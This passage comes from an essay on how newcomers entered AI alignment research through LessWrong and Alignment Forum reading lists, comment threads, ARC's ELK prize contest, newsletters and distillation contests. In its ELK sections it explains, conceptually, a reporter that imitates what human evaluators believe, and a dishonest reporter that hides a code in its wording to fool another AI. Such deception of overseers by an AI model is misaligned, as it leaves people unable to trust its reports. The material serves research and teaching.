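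Ngo added the fourth sequence in 2020. He asks why anyone should expect AGI to be dangerous in the first place, and he breaks the case into four premises:

1. People will build machines far more intelligent than themselves.
2. These machines will act as agents with large-scale goals of their own.
3. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
4. They will be able to take control of humanity's future.

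The conclusion depends on all four premises, so someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the whole argument at about 41 percent (0.8⁴). Ngo examines the existing arguments for each premise and adds considerations of his own. Under the third, he covers a distinction that alignment researchers use constantly, between outer misalignment, where developers train a system towards the wrong objective, and inner misalignment, where the objective is right but the system ends up with some other goal.

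Ngo assumes much less mathematics than Demski and Garrabrant. His readers come away with a list of claims and can work out which one they doubt, which is useful preparation for reading almost anything else in the field and for writing a first post that disagrees with it. The team put his sequence last, although these qualities would seem to make it the best place to start.

### How newcomers fared

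Evan R. Murphy, who had been a software engineer for eleven years at Google and several startups, found the Forum's guide in late 2021, when he was first becoming interested in alignment. He took it quite literally and started with the hand-drawn version of *Embedded Agency* because it was at the top of the list. In a comment under the guide, he recalled that it was a confusing introduction to alignment, although he came to appreciate it later. For a while he also did not realize there was anything important to read beyond the four sequences. He proposed adding the AGI Safety Fundamentals course and Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamp to the guide.

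Thomas Kwa replied that the list had become even more outdated since then. It had nothing on interpretability, and Christiano's work now went far beyond iterated amplification. Kwa thought the team should link to another guide. Two team members agreed that the section needed work. One offered to use a replacement paragraph if anybody sent one. The other had been meaning to update the section for a while and mentioned how much good material had come out in the past year and a half, which dates the exchange to around early 2023.

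This evidence is anecdotal. Murphy called his experience "just one data point of user testing," and nobody seems to have surveyed people who used the list. The comments also come from people who kept going. Someone who gave up on Löb's theorem would have had little reason to come back and report it, so the comments may well make the list look more effective than it was.

A data scientist in Finland gave a much longer account in 2022 of how she had failed to form a view on AI safety. She had a master's degree in the field and about five years' experience building machine-learning systems, and she helped run the national effective altruism group. In 2019 an acquaintance had recommended Christiano's papers. One that he had co-written looked to her like a list of ordinary good practice that industry would adopt anyway. In 2021 she read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which made her take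 the risk less seriously, and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which she liked much better. When she disagreed with friends, they sent her links that rarely dealt with what confused her. She wanted to know what data a hypothetical system would learn from and how accurate it would have to be.

She then took AGI Safety Fundamentals, which, unlike a sequence, included discussion groups. She became more talkative, but noticed that she was playing a part, using the right slang and references, while her real doubts remained. She also worried about what her friends would think of her. When she asked other participants with a machine-learning background what had persuaded them, all three who answered mentioned *Superintelligence*, the book that had put her off.

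Her reading was mostly different from the Forum's list, so her account does not test the four sequences, but it casts doubt on the idea that the list needed only classmates and a timetable. She was looking for someone who would explain their own beliefs and listen to her half-formed objections, which is close to what Hubinger thought new researchers needed from an experienced one. She did learn enough to answer a claim from her university's online course, which taught that a superintelligent machine would surely realize what its makers had meant. She could now explain why that was not reassuring.

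Ngo replied that he was often frustrated by how badly alignment researchers explained the problem to people in machine learning, and that this was his main reason for creating AGI Safety Fundamentals. She had objected to a passage in the curriculum that described simple models as deceiving their evaluators, and he rewrote it. The course had someone responsible for improving it, while the Forum's list depended on administrators who had many other duties.

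In September 2026 the AI Alignment Forum still recommended the same four sequences, three of them from 2018 and none on interpretability. Beginners can find Murphy's and Kwa's warnings further down the same page. LessWrong's general advice is no substitute, since *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* directs new users to highlights from the site's original writings on reasoning, to its library and to recent posts chosen by moderators.

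### A sequence by a recent reader

Murphy went on to write a sequence of his own. In January 2022, within months of finding the guide, he published a list of promising Forum posts that he thought had been overlooked. On 28 April he asked LessWrong readers to explain the difference between a training "step" and an "episode," two basic machine-learning terms. Two weeks later he published the first two posts of *Interpretability Research for the Most Important Century* (Murphy, 2022).

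The sequence answers a question from Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grantmaker, about which well-defined research activities were most likely to be useful for alignment. Murphy argues that interpretability is one of them. His main post takes about an hour to read and works through seven scenarios in which researchers understand the inside of a model to some degree. In one, they can reliably detect whether a model is pursuing a goal of its own and identify exactly what the goal is. Murphy concludes that this would essentially solve inner misalignment but leave outer misalignment unsolved, because researchers would still need to know which goal to give the model.

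He had written at length about the subject that the reading list left out. His example is encouraging, but he already had more than a decade of engineering experience, and one person's progress cannot show how much the four sequences contributed. Writing a sequence also did not guarantee him the feedback that the guide had suggested it could bring. The main post received 58 karma on LessWrong, a respectable score for a newcomer, but no comments.

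## Comment threads and contests as a substitute for supervision

If Murphy had written his main post as a doctoral student, he would have had a supervisor whose job included reading it. A supervisor suggests important problems that a beginner could finish, points out mistakes, judges over months whether the work is progressing, and eventually vouches for the student to employers. Someone learning alignment research on LessWrong had to get as much of this as possible from strangers. In its guide, the AI Alignment Forum welcomed any thought that a researcher would raise at a workshop or with a colleague in the lab, and referred people without such colleagues to LessWrong.

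Correcting mistakes is the part of supervision best suited to a public thread. It takes one reader who knows the answer and has ten minutes, and everyone else can read the correction. Most other parts of supervision require someone to follow the same person's work for a while. A stranger who answers a question about Löb's theorem does not know whether the questioner should be working on it, and karma shows how much readers liked one post, not whether its author is improving. Vouching for someone is a partial exception, because a good exchange stays on the site, where an employer can find it.

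Holden Karnofsky, whose question had prompted Murphy's sequence, wrote in January 2022 that alignment theory had no natural way of showing whether an insight was important. It also had little personal mentorship, he wrote, so people could easily spend years making "fake progress." He was urging his readers to enter a contest that he thought partly solved this problem.

### Places to ask

LessWrong had several places to ask questions, which differed mainly in who was likely to answer. Anyone could answer in the monthly open threads. Researchers sometimes held question-and-answer sessions, as Christiano did in spring 2021, where strangers could ask questions of someone who probably would not have had time to meet them. However, the researcher chose which questions to answer and had no obligation to look at a revised version of anyone's idea.

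From November 2021, MIRI published a long series of edited chat logs in which Yudkowsky argued with Ngo, Christiano, Shah and Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They disagreed about how hard alignment would be and how suddenly AI would become powerful. Readers commented under the installments, and in early 2022 MIRI added a thread for questions about the whole series. Students in a research group learn a lot by listening to senior people disagree, and the logs gave outsiders a similar opportunity. But the participants were writing for one another, so the logs were hard for beginners to follow.

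Other threads were meant for beginners. In June 2022 Aryeh Englander opened one on LessWrong for questions about AGI safety, however basic, and volunteers working with Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started a similar series in July. Newcomers no longer had to work out whether a question was good enough to post. But they still got help with one misunderstanding at a time, and the next person to answer might not have seen the previous exchange.

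In September 2021 the LessWrong team also began offering users with at least 100 karma feedback and proofreading on their drafts. This let people fix mistakes in private before publication, rather than in public comments afterward. But the karma requirement excluded most people writing a first post, and an editor who can see that an argument is unclear may not know whether it is wrong.

### The diamond in the vault

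The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu, ran the contest that Karnofsky recommended. In December 2021, Christiano, Xu and Cotra published a long report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Latent knowledge is information that a model has but may not reveal in its answers.

In the report's main example, an AI system operates the defenses of a vault that holds a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted video. A plan could end with the diamond gone and a picture of it in front of the camera. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have somehow represented what happened to the diamond. ARC wanted to train a second part, the reporter, to use that information when people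 ask whether the diamond is still there.

Let T(x) be the true answer in situation x, and H(x) the answer a person would give after studying the video. Developers can train the reporter only on situations where people know what happened, and in all of those

T(x) = H(x).

The reporter that ARC calls a direct translator and the one it calls a human simulator both get perfect scores in training. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the people watching, which is when those people need the truth.

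Checking more answers of the same kind will not separate the two, so most proposals add a penalty, R, for some feature of how the reporter reaches its answers. The method works if

R(direct translator) < R(human simulator).

For instance, simulating a person sounds complicated, so developers might penalize complexity. But suppose the predictor represents the world as billions of particles. Finding the diamond among them could take a more complicated program than imitating a person who looks at a video, and the penalty would then favor the wrong reporter. ARC treated the problem as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which the method fails. A single counterexample defeated a proposal, even if it was unlikely.

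### What an entrant had to do

Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for any proposal that survived every counterexample already published, even if it did not solve ELK. The top prize, $50,000, was for an idea that ARC had not considered and that either looked sufficiently promising or took a new idea to break. ARC listed nine features of the difficult cases, such as tampering so thorough that no later action would reveal it. It also warned that better training data would probably not be enough and advised entrants to look inside the model.

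The contest did several parts of a supervisor's job. ARC chose the problem, reduced it to a single move in a game and provided worked examples. It told people to ask "dumb" questions in the comments and said it would try to answer all of them. Anyone could email a rough outline, and ARC would try to reply with a short verdict, ranging from "This qualifies" to "This definitely doesn't qualify." If the organizers received several similar proposals, they could post the idea with a counterexample, and later entrants would have to address that counterexample too.

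Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, wrote that the main reason for the contest was to find people to hire, and that ARC worried about good candidates ruling themselves out. An ARC researcher offered a rough test for people with a technical degree and no background in alignment. If they could produce a decent proposal after about ten hours of reading, ten of clearing up confusions and ten of trying ideas, he would consider them a pretty good fit for alignment research. He added that failing the test did not show that someone was a poor fit.

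A few people recorded how long they spent. Karnofsky, who had almost no formal technical education but had talked with Christiano about AI many times, needed 20 to 30 hours. A manager at the Centre for Effective Altruism who had done some machine learning, but no safety research, took a week off. The manager found a method that got past the counterexamples to the penalties in the report but failed on a very similar one, and thought most of their learning had happened within three days. They came away more optimistic about alignment, partly because they had just been reading Yudkowsky's very pessimistic side of the MIRI debates.

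### A proposal in the comments

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered what they called a "stupid proposal." Developers would first train the reporter with an easily fooled evaluator, H₁. If the reporter learned to say whatever H₁ would believe, they would punish it severely and repeat the process with a slightly stronger evaluator, H₂. A human-level evaluator would be H₁₀₀. The commenter asked whether the system, since it was good at generalizing, wouldn't learn never to deceive anyone.

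In reply to a commenter's proposal, someone answering questions about the contest said that the reporter might instead learn to answer as the best-informed human would, and that such a human could still be missing things the predictor knew. The commenter did not see how the reporter could learn this from H₁ to H₁₀, which were all much weaker than a human. The person answering restated the proposal to check that they had understood it, then explained the objection. After a few rounds of increasingly strong evaluators, the reporter might extrapolate the series and skip to imitating H₁₀₀. It would then get a perfect score in training but still mislead people about anything H₁₀₀ could not detect.

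In the commenter's revised proposal, the developers would know the right answer to every training question but would deliberately make the evaluator wrong on about one in ten. The reporter would be rewarded for contradicting the evaluator on those questions and punished for agreeing. It would see the evaluator's answers, including the wrong ones, but never the correct answers that H₁₀₀ would give, so the commenter doubted that it could learn to imitate H₁₀₀. The commenter then noticed that the reporter might infer how H₁₀₀ thought from which lies went unpunished, and suggested punishing it slightly at random to prevent this.

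The revision was more precise, but the proposal still failed. The person replying asked the commenter to imagine drawing programs at random and keeping the first with a perfect training score. That program might imitate H₁₀₀ even if nobody had shown it how. Capable models can often handle things that were not in their training data, and the direct translator would also need abilities that nobody had demonstrated. The builder had to give a compelling reason why training would not produce the imitator.

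Someone who read this exchange without commenting could learn from a simple, memorable example why "the model was never shown that" is a weak argument, though a natural one. They could also learn what a proposal had to prove. The person replying agreed that the original method might produce honesty in practice, though they doubted it, and explained that this was not enough under the contest's worst-case rules. A reader who had drafted a similar proposal could have tested it against the barrel example before submitting it.

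The usefulness of a thread depended a lot on who replied. A self-described newcomer who had spent an hour on the idea suggested attaching to the diamond a chip that would send a signed, time-stamped signal. Another commenter, playing the thief, said they would detach the chip, or slice off that part of the diamond and take the rest. The newcomer then proposed chips on every side, fragile enough to break under a diamond cutter. These changes made the vault more secure but brought the discussion no closer to ELK, because ARC assumed that some tampering would escape every sensor people could think of.

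One entrant objected to the rules, arguing that the organizers could dismiss any solution unless they committed themselves to some assumptions about how the AI was built. Karnofsky saw an advantage in this strictness. Because one conceivable failure was enough to reject an idea, researchers could go through many ideas quickly and expect some definite progress every day. Rejecting ideas this way in research risks discarding methods that would work on real systems. It is easier to defend as an exercise for beginners, who quickly find out that an idea has failed and why.

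### Entries and prizes

When ARC announced the contest, it also awarded $11,000 to four people for proposals they had already made. One of them had been on LessWrong for about a month and said the award made them want to try harder at ELK. Another, David Dalrymple, received $5,000. In the comments on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, he said he would have been about half as likely to have his idea without reading an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He calculated Viteri's share of the credit using the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds over every order in which the contributors could join. Viteri adds nothing if he comes first and half the value if he comes second, so his share is (0 + ½) / 2 = ¼. Dalrymple suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize and believed that ARC had done so.

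The first deadline was 14 January 2022. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes for eight people, although it lists only seven because Jacob Hilton appears twice. Viteri won $10,000 for a proposal of his own. Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $15,000, but his seat on the board made him ineligible.

Entries then rose sharply, and ARC had received 197 proposals by the final deadline on 15 February. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About one proposal in six won a prize, with an average of roughly $7,800, but none won the $50,000.

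Sam Marks won $20,000, the largest award of the first round, for proposing a penalty on reporters that change their answers abruptly. For example, a robber might steal the diamond while raising a screen in front of the camera, taking one second to raise it on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames, and people watching notice nothing. Little has changed since the ninth attempt, so a direct translator gives nearly the same answer. A human simulator says the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts, then abruptly switches to saying it is safe.

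To apply the penalty, developers need to know when two situations are similar, and the obvious way to tell is to compare the predictor's internal states. ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its model of the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. The honest reporter would then have to change its answers abruptly, so the penalty could favor the simulator.

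The most popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. It accounted for 16 of the 29 entries that ARC lists under its prize-winning strategies. A dishonest reporter can defeat the simplest versions by hiding a code in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick was nearly always available, so proposals it defeated got at most an honorable mention. Proposals could win a prize if they removed unnecessary variation in wording and forced the answers to agree with one another. To defeat these, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its code in its choice of believable story, for example by inventing events on the dark side of the moon. The results therefore show readers fairly exactly why some ideas earned $5,000 and others only $1,000.

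### What ARC learned, and what became of the winners

The number of good submissions surprised the organizers, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most proposals used approaches that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already considered, and ARC had underestimated how similar they would be. For ARC's research, this was a modest return on $274,000. The results are better evidence that the contest worked as training, because many people who had never worked with Christiano reached ideas he had already thought of.

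The contest did not settle the research question. A LessWrong moderator later wrote that they knew of no proposal that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had considered both new and extremely promising. ARC kept working on ELK and released a paper, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, on an open problem central to its approach.

Some winners did go on to alignment research. Marks later worked on interpretability at Anthropic, as did Adam Jermyn, a former astrophysicist who had won with Nicholas Schiefer for a proposal about compressing the predictor's state. Hoagy Cunningham was first author of a widely read 2023 paper on finding understandable features inside language models. Hilton, who already worked at OpenAI, later joined ARC, the outcome the organizers had most wanted.

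These cases do not show that the contest caused the careers. People who will spend 30 hours on an abstract puzzle about a diamond are more likely than most to become researchers anyway. Many winners already worked in the field, including Demski of MIRI and Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind. The $274,000 therefore paid for both newcomers' first attempts and professionals' spare-time ideas, and ARC did not report how much went to each.

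### Too few people to answer

The other 141 proposals won nothing. ARC encouraged entrants to publish their proposals but did not publish all of them itself. Its list of strategies and counterexamples covered about 90 percent of submissions, so most unsuccessful entrants could find the general reason they had failed, but not always the specific one. After the results came out, one entrant posted a link to their submission and asked where they had gone wrong, or why the idea was not useful. The organizers admitted that they had made many uncertain judgments, had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest and did not have time to correct their mistakes. They warned that the lack of a prize was not a reliable sign of a proposal's value. A supervisor's verdict is more useful because the student can ask for the reasons behind it.

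Public comments made up for some of the missing supervision. Under the announcement of the contest results, an entrant who had not won asked about training many reporters and picking out the honest one afterwards. Since honest reporters would be rarer, the entrant expected them to show up as outliers when given strange inputs. A commenter with no obligation to give feedback replied that there are exponentially many ways to alter a human simulator, each more likely to arise than the honest reporter, so the outliers would mostly be simulators too. The entrant agreed that the idea was a dead end.

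Outside the contest, even a long and careful post could go unanswered, as Murphy's did. ARC's replies depended on a few people setting aside their own research for several weeks, and the manager who had taken a week off regretted that so few others could run such an event. An earlier contest had faded for similar reasons. Its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* attributes the decline to low prestige and the time it took to organize the rounds. Someone who looked through 16 of its awards could not find a winner with a full-time project outside alignment, and had not entered because they expected a good enough entry to take them about a month. Entering ELK took much less time, which may be one reason it attracted twice as many entries as all four earlier rounds combined.

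The researchers also gave attention to people they already knew. Karnofsky asked basic questions about a draft of the ELK report, and its authors rewrote passages to answer them. Cotra thought she would have had an even chance of winning $5,000 after about 20 hours' work, but acknowledged an "unfair advantage" because she talked to Christiano so often. ARC tried to counter this by answering strangers, and some unknown entrants won prizes. But one reader with a reasonable grasp of the problem got lost in the technical vocabulary, asked for a two-hour class over Zoom, and was advised to try a chat group or pay a tutor.

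Contestants could also learn a problem thoroughly without learning whether it mattered. Newcomers kept asking whether solving ELK would solve alignment, and whether the reporter would itself have to be superintelligent and therefore dangerous. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, discussed in posts seven and nine months after the report whether ELK dealt with the core of the alignment problem. Anyone who entered in January had committed their 30 hours long before they could read his view, whereas a supervisor who shared his doubts could have mentioned them on the first day.

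The risk of being wrong in public put some people off altogether. A machine-learning engineer with about seven years' experience thought of two strategies within two hours but did not want to submit them because they might waste ARC's time. Someone from ARC had to ask to see them. At least eight comments in the contest thread apologize for a "stupid," "dumb" or "naive" question or idea. Some of this was politeness, since the organizers had used the word "dumb" themselves, but other remarks seemed more serious. One entrant, who had also picked up some basic machine learning, wondered whether the time they had spent in "blind alleys" reflected on their fitness for the field. The entrant who attacked the contest's rules wrote from a throwaway account. One first-round winner, who received $10,000, asked ARC to publish only the initial P.

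## Newsletters, annual reviews and distillation posts

A researcher who answers a question in a comment thread helps the person who asked and anyone else who reads the exchange. Writing the answer up properly takes longer, but it can reach people the researcher will never have time to talk to. On LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, this kind of writing took two main forms. Newsletters and reviews selected and summarized new work, so that readers could keep up and decide what to read in full. Distillations explained an existing piece of research more clearly than the original had, so that more people could use it.

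### The Alignment Newsletter

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and continued it after he moved to DeepMind. Roughly once a week, subscribers got an email summarizing new papers and posts. Each entry named the work's author and its summarizer, and kept the summary separate from the summarizer's opinion. A newcomer could therefore learn a paper's claims before reading what someone in the field thought of them. Shah also kept a public spreadsheet of every summary, and Robert Miles recorded the issues as a podcast.

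In his *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), Shah compared the readership with the figures from two years earlier.

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Opened a typical issue | Just over 50% (about 450 people) | 39% (about 950) |
| Clicked on a link | 10–15% (about 90–130) | 4% (about 100) |

Twice as many people were opening each issue, though Shah had done nothing to publicize the newsletter. But if the click rates are shares of all subscribers, the number who clicked through to an original paper had hardly changed. Shah suggested that readers had less need to click because his summaries now explained more, and that he was covering fewer items.

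The 950 people who opened the email were many times the estimated number then doing full-time technical alignment work, so most of them must have been outside that group. It is unknown how many were trying to join it.

Shah distinguished between summaries that advertise a paper and summaries that explain it. An advertisement gives the problem and the result, so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation also gives the key insight behind the result, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that readers can benefit without reading the paper. Over the years he had moved towards explanations. Some issues were close to distillations because they covered a single topic, such as assistance games, in which a machine tries to help a person but has to work out what the person wants.

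He had also become more selective. About a year after he entered the field, his views seemed to change every couple of months, but by 2021 they had settled, and he chose papers partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He expected other researchers to choose quite different papers, especially academic ones, and he told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of anyone's research. When he was lukewarm about a paper, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it. Experienced readers could allow for all this, but a beginner who relied on the newsletter got one well-informed person's picture of the field and had no easy way to tell what was missing.

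Writing for the newsletter was another way to learn. After a call for contributors, Shah added six people to the existing three and found them even easier to train than he had expected. Most of the new contributors wrote a fair number of good summaries and then effectively left. By 2021 over half of the nine had stopped, and Shah was writing most of the content again. He considered the arrangement a success but did not look for replacements, because the newsletter was now more about his own views. He was still willing to take anyone who could commit to about 20 summaries.

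The last episode of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* covers issue 173 and dates from 21 July 2022. It is unclear why the newsletter stopped, but it had already slowed down. Shah had reached issue 145 by the time of the retrospective, and the remaining 28 came out about once every two and a half weeks on average. He wrote most of the newsletter alongside a research job, and in 2021 he was still unsure how much difference it made.

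### Overviews of the field

Several people wrote overviews to help readers see how new papers fitted together. A writer using the name Larks published an annual review that combined a survey of the literature with a comparison of charities, partly to help donors decide which organizations to support. Dan Hendrycks launched the ML Safety Newsletter in 2021, mainly for machine-learning researchers.

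Neel Nanda wrote an overview for people who already knew why alignment might matter but not what alignment researchers worked on. He had spent the previous year trying to enter the field and had found it confusing. The overview began as his final project in the first run of a course that Richard Ngo organized, and a 4,000-word version came out around the end of 2021. Nanda sorted research by its motivation. He found it easier to see why one person wrote about decision theory and another trained language models if he saw both as attempts to answer how to make AGI safe. One reader had read several of the standard books and much other material without being able to tell these approaches apart.

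More than 30 people had given Nanda feedback, but mostly on the details of each section. He had received little feedback on the categories themselves and guessed that other researchers would find them "reasonable but controversial."

The following August, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022) surveyed the field by organization and research program in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. Larsen wrote most of it while in the SERI MATS mentorship program. A table of 24 entries lists the problem each group was working on, its approach and its approximate size, and the text adds the pair's blunt opinions. Larsen thought that Anthropic's work on making a language model helpful, honest and harmless did not tackle the core problems, and he doubted that its interpretability research would scale to AGI.

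Larsen and Lifland expected to get some things wrong and hoped readers would correct them, which happened at least twice. Larsen rewrote part of the entry on the Center for AI Safety after an employee there commented, and a comment from Jesse Clifton led to an update on the Center on Long-Term Risk. But Larsen and Lifland knew little about most academic work on alignment and included only a few academics. Shah had also expected his choice of academic papers to be the most personal part of his selection, so a newcomer who used both sources could easily have missed research at universities.

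Nanda and Larsen were both fairly new to the field when they wrote their overviews. Newcomers may be drawn to writing overviews because they have the most use for them and still remember what confused them.

### Research debt

Each of these overviews took 70 hours or more, which was time well spent if it saved 100 people an hour each. In *Research Debt*, Chris Olah and Shan Carter (2017) argued for this kind of work in general. They compared a research field to a mountain. New researchers climb it by learning what others have done, and at the top they add a few stones, which makes the climb longer for the next person. They called the climb a debt, by analogy with technical debt, which programmers build up when they write code quickly and leave it hard to maintain.

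The debt grows because one person explains and many people have to understand. As Olah and Carter pointed out, the cost of explaining an idea stays the same as a group grows, while the cost of understanding rises with every new member. Suppose each of *n* researchers writes up one idea and reads everyone else's. The group then produces *n* explanations but has to do

*n*(*n* − 1)

readings. That is 90 readings for a group of 10 and 2,450 for a group of 50. An author in the larger group who spends ten extra hours on clarity breaks even if each of the other 49 saves about 12 minutes.

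Olah and Carter argued that explaining an idea well often requires transforming it, which can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it did. They also thought that people who wanted to do this work had no career path and few role models, because other researchers did not count it as a real contribution. Distill, the online journal that Olah had founded and that published their essay, went on hiatus in July 2021.

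The idea had reached the Alignment Forum by August 2020, when Raemon (2020) quoted the essay in *Distillation & Pedagogy* and defined distillation as making a complex subject easier to understand. One LessWrong reader objected to the word, arguing that distilling a liquid concentrates it, whereas a good explanation of a dense proof is usually longer than the proof.

### The call for distillers

In April 2022 the independent researcher John Wentworth applied the argument to alignment in *Call For Distillers*. His reasoning has four steps:

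1. Many technical alignment researchers are bad or mediocre at explaining their ideas.
2. Explaining well takes even a good writer a lot of time, which delays results. Wentworth had published one of his own about two months after he had the rough mathematics, and he still did not think he had explained it very well.
3. Somebody else could do much of this work. It requires a talent for inventing examples and for finding the intuitive story behind an argument, which people can have without having produced the argument.
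4. A beginner can start without anyone's permission, and the results are easy to show to a funder.

He concluded that the field had room for people who specialized in distillation. An independent distiller would explain published work, as Miles did in his videos for a somewhat wider audience. An adjunct distiller would work with one researcher or a small team and regularly write up what they were thinking. His example was Mark Xu, who had done this for Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano.

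Readers mostly questioned the third step. One could not understand how anybody came up with useful mathematics without already having examples and an intuitive story in mind. If that is right, the author could write these down with less effort than a stranger would need to reconstruct them. A mathematician who worked in two areas, one that expected authors to explain themselves and one that tolerated poor explanations, was skeptical about asking less of researchers. These objections apply less to the adjunct role, since an adjunct can ask the researcher for the missing example. But Wentworth considered that role harder to get, because the distiller has to find someone to work with.

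The fourth step was also harder than it looked. A chemistry student who wanted to start did not know which research was worth distilling or what a great distillation looked like. Another reader sent them details of a group that practiced distilling alignment research together. According to *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)*, its organizers had begun planning a course around the time of Wentworth's post, but it had become more like a study circle.

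### A contest for students

Later that month, the effective altruism group at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a distillation contest in *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022). Entrants had to choose a post or paper, identify the parts that needed a clearer explanation, and write one that included a new example or application. First prize was $2,500 and second prize $1,250, with up to five awards of $500 and ten of $250. The suggested texts included the report on eliciting latent knowledge and, more surprisingly, Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, which the Forum was already recommending to beginners.

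The contest was meant to recruit people at least as much as to produce explanations. The organizer wanted to reach computer-science students who had never heard of alignment and let them test whether the work suited them. Only enrolled students could enter, which excluded the independent newcomers who relied most on LessWrong. When a reader asked about people teaching themselves, the organizer explained that the purpose was to build up university groups.

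By the deadline on 20 May, 165 people had registered an interest and students at 26 universities had submitted 48 entries. Five judges, all active in alignment, scored the entries, with two judges for each. Because some judges were more generous than others, the organizer divided each score by that judge's average, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Seventeen entries, about one in three, won prizes totaling around $9,000. Prizes in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge had been harder to win, but were about fifteen times as large on average.

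The organizer and her helpers spent 130 to 150 hours on the contest, or about three hours per entry. Most of the five Berkeley entrants were new to the group, and a couple of the newcomers later joined its reading groups or social events, though these numbers are too small to draw much from. The organizer also asked Wentworth about the winner, Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student who had distilled one of Wentworth's posts. Wentworth said Khoja seemed to be at about the right level for SERI MATS.

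### One post, two explanations

Khoja's source was Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021), which proposes a way to study the agents produced by a selection process such as evolution, a market or the training of a model. Wentworth looks for an agent's "type signature", a programming term for the kinds of input a function takes and the kinds of output it gives. For an agent, he uses the term to cover what parts it has, what passes between those parts and the world, and how this abstract description corresponds to the physical system. His main example is the coherence theorems, which show that "any non-dominated strategy is equivalent to maximization of Bayesian expected utility."

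That phrase contains a lot. A strategy is non-dominated if no other strategy does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ P(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*),

where P(*s*) is how likely the agent considers state *s* of the world, *u*(*a*, *s*) is a score for what would happen, and the sum covers every state. According to the theorems, an agent with a non-dominated strategy behaves as if it were doing this calculation, whatever is actually going on inside it.

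Shah was the first to try a shorter version, drafting a newsletter entry in a comment under the post. He wrote that selection theorems were useful because they would reveal likely properties of the agents people build. Wentworth replied that this was valid but left out the use he found more interesting. Because evolution selected humans, he explained, better theorems could help researchers work out what human values are. Shah wrote that he should have been able to see this from the post, and he rewrote the entry. He changed the wording again after Wentworth made two minor corrections.

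Khoja's *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022) assumes almost no technical background and begins with robots that mop and polish floors. Robot A wants a polished floor until it has one and then wants the polish gone, so it applies and removes polish forever. If someone holds a photograph of another room in front of its camera, A acts as if it were in that room. Robot B moves on when the floor is finished, and it tries to look around the photograph. Robot C gives its instructions in words and stands next to the mop repeating "pick up mop." These failures come from poor choices in the type signature, specifically A's goals, A's model of the world and the form of C's output. Khoja adds that treating the current picture as the whole world, as A does, would be fine for playing Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything that matters.

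Khoja then explains that the coherence theorems assume that the environment selects agents for how much they have of some measurable resource, that the agents have a set of possible states of the world, that every action is a bet, and that something in the agent chooses between bets. The conclusion about expected utility follows only under these assumptions, and he warns that people often apply it without checking them. A beginner would understand this much more easily from his version than from the original.

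The main mistake is in the robots. Khoja writes that A got stuck because its goal took the current state of the room as an input, while B's goal did not depend on the state of the room. A commenter who considered this the best-written entry so far pointed out that B's goal probably depends on the room as well. The difference is in what it does with that information. B gives each state a score, *u*, and acts to raise it. To go around in circles as A does, B would need

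*u*(polished) > *u*(unpolished) and *u*(unpolished) > *u*(polished),

which is impossible. A has no such score. It has a rule that names a preferred next state for each current one, and nothing prevents the rule from leading back to where it started. Another reader thought Khoja's sentence could be read correctly, and Khoja offered to fix it after the contest. It is still in the post.

Khoja's version does not mention human values, so it also leaves out the point that Shah had missed at first. It replaces Wentworth's detailed advice on how to start proving new theorems with a link at the end. Readers could understand the idea from Khoja alone, but they still had to read Wentworth if they wanted to work on it.

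### Errors and credit

When the Berkeley group announced its contest, one reader worried that students could write convincing explanations with subtle misunderstandings that only a specialist would notice. Khoja's slip is a harmless example. The overview by Larsen and Lifland, which received far more votes from readers, contains a more misleading mistake. They write that training the reporter on human answers encourages the predictor to imitate what a person would believe. In the Alignment Research Center's problem, the reporter, not the predictor, may learn to do this. A newcomer who started with the overview could easily misunderstand why the problem is hard.

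The best protection against inaccuracy is to let the original author read a draft, as Shah's exchange with Wentworth shows. This takes a few minutes of an expert's time, much less than writing the explanation would. The original author can only check accuracy, though. One LessWrong reader suggested testing a draft's clarity by watching someone from the intended audience read it and think aloud.

Distillers may also get less credit than people with new ideas. A commenter on Wentworth's post warned that distilling could even damage an academic career. The commenter had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on aging in livelier language for his blog, crediting its author in full. He described the project on a Reddit forum for academics, where several people called it theft and told him he was unfit for graduate school. Another commenter on the post replied that academics generally like people to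 try to understand their work, and that a sentence naming the source would nearly always be enough. The Reddit reaction is weak evidence of a career risk, because he had initially written that he would "publish" the piece, and many readers apparently thought he meant in a journal under his own name.

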